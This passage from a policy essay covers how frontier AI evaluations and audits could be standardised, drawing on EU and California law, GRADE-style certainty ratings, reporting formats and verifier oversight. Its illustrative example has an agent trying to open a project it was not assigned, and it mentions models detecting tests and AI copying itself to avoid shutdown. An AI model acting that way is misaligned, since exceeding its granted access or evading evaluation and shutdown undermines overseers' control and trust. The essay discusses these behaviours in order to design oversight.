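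The hypothetical developer would find these terms much harder to meet. A score four points below the company's own threshold doesn't obviously leave a safety margin. The company would also have to explain why a virology exam shows what a beginner could do with the model. Competent outside evaluators might run the trial with beginners before the release.

Still, the developer makes the initial judgement and doesn't need the Commission's approval to release a model. If the Commission has concerns, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require more safeguards if it finds serious evidence of systemic risk, and can ultimately have the model restricted or withdrawn. None of the American instruments in the table gives officials a comparable power to act on their own assessment of the risk. How often the Commission uses this power will depend on whether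 the AI Office has enough skilled people to challenge a developer's explanation.

Signing the Code is voluntary. When it opened for signature in 2025, Meta declined and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. A company that doesn't sign must still meet the Act's duties and show the Commission that it does so by other adequate means.

### How harmonised standards create a presumption

EU product laws often set general requirements and leave the technical details to standards, which European standards organisations write at the European Commission's request. If the Commission accepts a standard, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. The standard is then "harmonised", and a company that follows it gets a presumption of conformity with the legal requirements the standard covers.

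Normally, a developer would have to explain why its testing methods satisfied the Act. If it followed a harmonised standard for testing, its methods would be presumed to satisfy the Act, and the Commission would have to explain why they did not. The presumption would not extend to the separate duty to protect the model from attack unless the standard also covered that duty.

The Code has a weaker effect. Developers can rely on it to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is available, but the Act gives the presumption only to those who follow the standard. The first European work on AI standards concentrated on high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, so the Code has been the main practical guide for frontier developers. (An international standard such as ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't create the presumption by itself.)

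A harmonised standard would make verdicts more consistent, but it could also make a poor test harder to challenge. If a standard accepted the virology exam and the 80% threshold, the invented developer would be presumed to comply with the law. Someone would then need evidence like the trial with beginners to rebut that presumption.

### "Trust but verify" and who writes the criteria

In *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi and twelve co-authors defend the approach behind SB 53. They argue that lawmakers face an evidence dilemma. AI changes so quickly that early rules may lock in ineffective policies, but waiting for better evidence leaves the public exposed. Companies hold much of the relevant expertise, so lawmakers let them design their own risk management and require them to disclose the evidence behind it. Public bodies can then check the companies' claims and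 use what they learn to write better rules.

The recent history of AI tests supports the first part of this argument. A law that based its threshold on METR's time horizons would already be hard to apply to GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer can replace a bad measure in its own framework much faster than a legislature can amend a law.

Independent checking is less developed. SB 53 doesn't require an audit, SB 813 doesn't require anyone to hire a verifier, and officials receive summaries of internal-use risk assessments that the companies write themselves. Ziosi and her co-authors accept that California needs to go beyond SB 53 by strengthening its evaluation ecosystem and making sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. They also disclose that one co-author now works at Anthropic, another works at the state office that handles SB 53's reports, and an adviser to the project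 works at OpenAI. These moves don't make the argument wrong, but they are a good reason to look closely at how much discretion it leaves to companies.

The strongest objection is that companies write the criteria by which officials judge them, which can punish the more careful company. Suppose one developer promises 20 days of outside testing before every release but once allows only 15. Another promises outside testing "where appropriate" and allows none. The first has broken its framework, while the second can argue that it has complied. Developers that want to reduce the risk of penalties therefore have a reason to choose the second developer's wording.

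Publication limits this problem to some extent, because customers and journalists can compare the two frameworks. Officials could also require more detail, and Ziosi and her co-authors treat how much to require as one of California's main choices. But a detailed framework can still contain a bad threshold. The EU's Code addresses this more directly by making developers justify their criteria to an authority that can disagree. Under SB 53, the invented developer only has to explain how it sets its threshold and then keep to it.

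## How a shared evidence standard could be designed and agreed

Current laws mostly leave assessors to decide how much evidence is enough, and many assessors decide this separately with each client. In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an AI evaluation company, says she helps clients define what "good" means in every project. Tests designed this way can suit the client very well, but their results are hard to compare across firms.

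A shared standard could specify what an evaluation must accomplish and let evaluators choose the test for each system, as Chowdhury suggests.

### What the standard has to settle

The evidence required should depend on the type of claim. If a developer says its safety committee reviewed a model, meeting minutes and interviews may be enough. If it says an agent rarely breaks a rule, the assessor needs a count of tasks and violations, and an estimate of how many violations the monitors miss. A claim that a model can't do something calls for a long, well-equipped attempt to make it do so. If the standard listed acceptable evidence for each type of claim, a developer couldn't offer meeting minutes as proof that its filters stop attackers.

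Minimum procedures are useful when they address the hazard directly or preserve evidence the assessor will need. A long list of them would take up assessors' time and reward developers for paperwork.

Outcome thresholds make verdicts more consistent, but they are hard to choose. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) describe a Chinese technical standard for generative AI that requires a model to refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The second limit prevents a developer from passing with a model that refuses everything. But a 95% refusal rate, like the 99% rate in the refusal test, gives little protection against someone who keeps asking. Hadfield and Clark say the standard's effect on quality and cost is still unknown.

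The standard also needs rules for missing evidence and for when a verdict lapses. A new model version is an obvious reason to withdraw a verdict, but a supplier can also change a component without the developer noticing. Owotogbe and colleagues asked practitioners what their list of audit requirements had left out, and the only addition concerned external components and supply chains.

### A specimen for one claim

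The example below is for the invented bug-fixing agent that four assessors judged differently. It replaces "the agent stays within its authorised scope" with a claim that specifies a version, a setting and a rate. The numbers are illustrative.

| Item | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Claim | In ordinary work, version 3 of the agent opens or changes a project it wasn't assigned in fewer than 1 task in 1,000 |
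| Operational evidence | Logs of every task since version 3 went into use; 100 harmless violations, planted without warning the monitoring staff; a week in which an outside tester logs in as the agent and tries to reach other projects |
| Procedural evidence | A review of the agent's permissions in the past 90 days; a search for passwords in files the agent can read; a written cause and remedy for every violation and near miss |
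| Pass mark | The 95% upper limit on the violation rate, adjusted for what the monitors miss, is below 1 in 1,000; the company has closed every route the tester found, and the tester has confirmed this |
| Near misses | An attempt counts as a violation unless a safeguard designed to stop it did so |
| Conflicting evidence | If test scenarios show a higher rate than the claim allows, the company must show why ordinary work is different |
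| Missing evidence | A task without a log counts as a violation unless the company shows that the agent couldn't have caused the gap; without a permissions review, the assessor can't support the claim |
| Verdict lapses | After six months, or on a new model version, a new tool or permission, or a violation that the monitors missed |
| Report | The verdict and its certainty, the versions and dates covered, the access requested and refused, who paid, any redactions and any dissent |

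The procedures cover problems the counts can miss. If the agent has permission to open the payments project but has never used it, the problem won't show up in 4,000 clean logs, but a permissions review should find it. The planted violations and the outside tester show whether the company's controls work in practice.

The company's record included 4,000 tasks since the last update. If the monitors caught 90 of the 100 planted violations, the upper limit with no violations would be $3/(0.9 \times 4{,}000)$, or about 0.8 per 1,000, which passes. But the agent tried to open another team's project and failed only because a password had expired. If this happened after the update, it counts as one violation, and the limit rises to about 1.3 per 1,000. The company would then need roughly 5,300 tasks in total, with no second violation, to bring the limit below 1 per 1,000.

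It would also have to do the missing permissions review and explain the 1% violation rate in the test scenarios. All four assessors could probably agree that the record doesn't support the claim yet and tell the company what would change their minds. They might still disagree about whether 1 in 1,000 is low enough, because that depends on what the neighbouring projects contain.

### What GRADE could contribute

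Medicine had a similar problem in the late 1990s. Groups writing guidelines for doctors rated evidence on many different scales, so the same trials could count as strong evidence in one guideline and weak in another. In 2000, researchers began work on a common method called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which more than 100 organisations now use.

GRADE has four levels of certainty: high, moderate, low and very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies usually starts at low. Reviewers can lower the rating for five reasons:

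- **Risk of bias:** the researchers ran the studies in a way that could distort the results.
- **Inconsistency:** the studies disagree for no clear reason.
- **Indirectness:** the patients, treatments or outcomes differ from the ones the guideline is about.
- **Imprecision:** the studies leave a wide range of plausible effects.
- **Publication bias:** researchers or sponsors probably left unfavourable results unpublished.

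Reviewers can raise the rating of observational evidence if the effect is very large, if bigger doses produce bigger effects, or if the likely biases would have hidden the effect instead of creating it.

Suppose three good trials find that a drug prevents strokes in people in their fifties, and a doctor wants to know whether to give it to people in their eighties. Reviewers might lower the certainty one level because the patients differ, and a second level because the confidence interval includes both a large benefit and slight harm. They would then rate the evidence as low certainty, even though it came from randomised trials.

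A guideline panel decides separately whether to recommend the drug and whether the recommendation should be strong or weak. It also considers side effects, costs and what patients value. Strong recommendations usually need good evidence, but a panel can make one on low-certainty evidence when, for example, patients will probably die without treatment.

Rating certainty separately from recommendations, as methods like GRADE do, would help AI assessors. If two people shared a 5% doubt about an agent but disagreed about how much harm a mistake would do, they would report the same certainty but give different recommendations. Readers could then see what they disagreed about. An assessor could also say, "We have low certainty that this model is dangerous, and we strongly recommend delaying its release."

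Most of the reasons for lowering a rating would also apply to AI evaluations. In the refusal test, the assessor might lower the rating for indirectness if the 1,000 requests were unlike an attacker's, and again if the model could detect that it was being tested. METR's wide intervals would count as imprecision. If a developer commissioned ten reviews and published only seven, the assessor should suspect publication bias.

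GRADE's starting levels would be harder to carry over. GRADE mostly rates evidence about the effects of treatments, which randomised trials measure well. Trials can also measure how much a model helps beginners, but they don't suit a claim that nobody can steal the model's weights, and AI assessors have no accepted ranking of evidence for claims like that. Medical reviewers can combine trials from different decades because people's bodies change little, while an AI developer may replace its model within months. Unlike a disease, an attacker might also read a published evaluation and look for a way around the safeguards.

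GRADE still requires judgement, so two reviewers can disagree about whether a difference between patients is serious enough to lower the rating. But they have to write down each reason, as auditors do in their files.

### Three formats for reporting results

Assessors can't rate evidence that a report leaves out. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes that every report describe the auditors, what they evaluated and how, their access and resources, how they were chosen and paid, and who reviewed their work. Each report should also justify the main choices and state its assumptions and limitations.

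Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports on frontier models, dated from 2023 to early 2025, for how thoroughly they covered each item. A full account scored 2, a minimal one 1 and no account 0. The overall average was 0.86. Reports scored highest on limitations (1.30) and on what the evaluators had tested (1.25), and much lower on access and resources (0.35) and on the selection and payment of auditors (0.15). All seven reports from METR, Apollo and government institutes scored zero on selection and payment. These scores measure only disclosure, so a report that explained why nobody had reviewed its methods could get full marks for review. Practice may have improved since, because several of the 2026 agreements disclosed their terms of access.

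Evaluation cards are meant to make individual scores comparable. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) assembles them automatically from existing databases, partly because evaluators have rarely adopted forms they must fill in by hand. A card traces each score to the exact test behind it. For example, GPT-5's claimed score of 0.994 on the MATH benchmark is actually its accuracy on one part of MATH-500, a smaller version.

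The researchers applied the cards to about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. Of these results, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, and the median benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation the researchers looked for. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. When several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in about half the cases. An assessor who sees a single published score therefore has good reason to ask for the settings and a second measurement.

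STREAM is a narrower standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities. Tegan McCaslin and colleagues published it in 2025, starting with chemical and biological risks. Evaluators who follow it should explain which threat a test relates to, how they built and graded it, how hard they tried to elicit the model's ability, how people performed on the same test, and how the results affected their conclusion about risk.

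An assessor of the claim about biological weapons could use STREAM for the tests and an audit card for the terms of the audit, but neither format covers whether the results are good enough. A developer could complete every field for a virology exam that provides little evidence about beginners, so a shared standard should require a complete report before assessment but give no further credit for it.

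### Who could set and police the standard

An organisation that writes good rules may be badly placed to enforce them, so these jobs could go to different bodies.

| Body | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator of auditors, like the PCAOB | Can inspect auditors' work and punish bad audits | Needs a law, money and scarce experts |
| Audit standards boards, like the IAASB | Know how to write rules on evidence, independence and reporting | Have little technical knowledge of frontier models |
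| Licensed verification organisations | Have an incentive to develop better tests | May compete to please developers |
| ISO and European committees | Can get agreement across countries and industries | Usually take years |
| Government AI institutes | Can test models and use secret information about threats | Depend on political support and often on voluntary access |

Brundage and colleagues want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The nonprofit would set standards, subject to government approval, and could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Accreditation would have several tiers, with separate endorsements for specialities, so an organisation that is good at testing for biological risks wouldn't automatically qualify to review computer security.

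Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. In recent years its inspectors have found serious gaps in the evidence behind roughly four in ten of the audits they examined. The inspectors choose many audits that look risky, so the figure overstates the problem across the industry, but it still suggests that professional standards need inspectors to check that auditors follow them. An equivalent body for AI would have only a few frontier developers to cover, so it could recheck part of every audit.

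Hadfield and Clark would give private organisations more responsibility. Under their proposal, a government sets the required outcome and licenses several private regulators that can show they achieve it. Every developer must hire one of them but can switch. The regulators compete on cost and efficiency, while the government audits them and can suspend or revoke their licences. For biological weapons, an expert group might start with a general requirement of "high confidence" that attackers can't make a model help them, then add specific measures as it learned more. (Clark works at Anthropic, which such a regulator would oversee.)

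Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a version in which companies opt in to earn a trusted signal and legal clarity. The FRONTIER Act would instead require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, support the bill, arguing that no independent institution would have discovered the summer's incidents if the companies had kept quiet. That is a good argument for independent investigation, but a verifier who reviewed only a company's safety framework might also have missed the incidents.

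Separate national and state schemes could force developers to pass many similar audits. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed California's auditing laws partly for this reason, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that, to limit the duplication, the state's scheme must accept audits done for substantially similar requirements, after a check for gaps. An executive order has moved the deadline for the state's criteria for verifiers forward to 1 May 2027. Hadfield and Clark suggest that several countries could license the same private regulator, even if each set its own outcomes.

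### The credit-rating objection

Scholl's *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* compares licensed verifiers to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans, and a bank that didn't get the top rating could go to a more lenient agency. The government had certified the agencies, but strict ratings would have lost them business immediately, while any penalty for bad ratings was years away and too small to threaten their survival. Scholl expects AI verifiers to do the minimum the government requires, as quickly and cheaply as they can.

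Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, rejects two defences of licensed verification. The first is that the government can revoke the licence of any verifier that is too lenient. To do this fairly, the government would need experts who can challenge the verifiers' technical judgements, and a lack of such experts is the reason given for using private verifiers. The second is that people trust the safety mark of Underwriters Laboratories (UL), a private company, even though manufacturers pay for its tests. UL began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who lost money when buildings burned. Its mark still works because the people who buy a toaster are usually the ones it might hurt, whereas an AI agent can attack a company that never bought it.

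Weil is right about the expertise, but his argument is stronger for some risks than for others. If a verifier approves self-driving cars that crash too often, officials can see this in the accident figures and revoke its licence. But a verifier could approve unsafe models for years before one contributed to a biological attack, so officials couldn't rely on outcomes. They could instead send verifiers records with serious faults planted in them and revoke the licence of any verifier that repeatedly missed the faults. This would still require experts, though probably fewer than auditing every developer directly.

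Random assignment would stop developers from shopping for lenient verifiers, as it did for factories in Gujarat. Scholl objects that it would also remove the competition that is supposed to improve verifiers' methods. As a compromise, developers could choose their main verifier, and the government could randomly assign a second one to repeat part of the work. Verifiers could still compete on price and method, but being lenient would be riskier.

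Weil would prefer to make developers buy liability insurance. An insurer that underestimated the risk would have to pay for the resulting harm, so it would have good reason to check a developer's safeguards carefully. Weil accepts that this works badly for the worst catastrophes, because an insurer with $10 billion can lose only 1% of the cost of a $1 trillion disaster. He therefore wants insurers to disclose their risk assessments, and he wants public oversight of the risks that premiums don't reflect.

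### How people could reach agreement

Committees can agree fairly easily on what a standard should cover. In the survey by Owotogbe and colleagues, 81% of 5,504 ratings supported the proposed requirements for robustness audits. But those requirements were general. Practitioners who agree that every audit needs an acceptance criterion may still disagree about whether the limit should be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million.

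International committees are also slow. An ISO standard can take about three years, long enough for roughly ten major model releases at the pace Gomez and colleagues cite. European committees missed a 2025 deadline for standards on high-risk AI. Hadfield and Clark cite an international effort to harmonise the regulation of medical devices, which began in 1992 and failed after 20 years, largely because countries couldn't coordinate the necessary changes to their laws.

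Splitting the standard would be a sensible way to save time. An international committee could write the parts that change slowly, such as the rules on independence, missing evidence and reporting. A smaller technical group could update the tests and thresholds several times a year, publishing its reasons and any dissent.

National AI institutes have already tested models together. In November 2024, institutes from the United States, Britain and Singapore tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B for its academic knowledge, its tendency to make up answers and its performance in several languages. Later exercises involved more countries and included AI agents. The institutes wanted to improve their methods more than to judge the models. They found that small choices, such as the wording of instructions or a setting that controls randomness, could change the results. They also learned to read the record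 of an agent's actions as well as its final score, because an agent can fail for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested.

A committee could find out which instructions in a draft standard are too vague by having several institutes use it to test the same model. If three institutes get refusal rates of 99%, 97% and 84%, the draft probably leaves something important unspecified. Matching rates would show that the test is repeatable, but the institutes may still disagree about whether the result justifies a release.

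People who disagree about the evidence can also design a study together, an approach the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called adversarial collaboration. They agree beforehand on the method and on which results would count against each side. For example, METR and Anthropic could choose the models and the baseline period for the next measurement of Anthropic's research pace before anyone saw the data. They could also agree on how confident they would have to be to conclude that the pace had doubled.

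This approach may not bring people's overall views much closer. In a study that the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2024, 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics discussed their disagreement over about eight weeks. At the end, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. But they identified future evidence that would matter to both groups, including whether evaluators find that AI systems can copy themselves and avoid being shut down. A standard only needs this narrow kind of agreement, because assessors can accept the same test of a claim without sharing a view of the future.

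### Blind duplicate audits

The most direct way to test a standard is to give the same record to two teams, neither of which knows the other's verdict. Some teams should use the standard and others their usual methods, so that the organisers can tell whether the standard improved anything.

There are too few frontier developers to supply many real records. Organisers could start with four real records and make ten versions of each, planting a serious fault in half of them. Two reviews of each version would make 80 reviews. If no team saw two versions of the same record, each could do at most four reviews, so the organisers would need at least 20 teams. At the $300,000 to $600,000 that Brundage and colleagues estimate for even a basic audit, the reviews would cost $24 million to $48 million. A shorter exercise, with one claim per record and a week for each review, would be much cheaper but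 wouldn't test how well teams find evidence inside a company.

Suppose each team correctly supports or rejects the claim for 90% of the records, and the teams' mistakes are independent. Two teams would then agree on 82% of the records, which is a kappa of 0.64 when half the records are faulty. To reach a kappa of 0.8, each team would have to be right about 95% of the time. A kappa of at least 0.6 therefore seems a reasonable first target for serious claims, provided that teams also catch at least 90% of the planted faults and do clearly better than teams without the standard. Even with 40 pairs of verdicts, a measured agreement of 85% would have a 95% confidence interval of about 71% to 93%, so a single exercise couldn't show whether teams had met the target.

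High agreement between two teams can mean that they make the same mistakes. If each team were right on 90% of the records and they agreed on 95%, both would be wrong on 7.5%, compared with 1% if their mistakes were independent. The standard might then be leading everyone to overlook the same faults. The organisers should look at what those faults have in common and revise the standard before it becomes compulsory.
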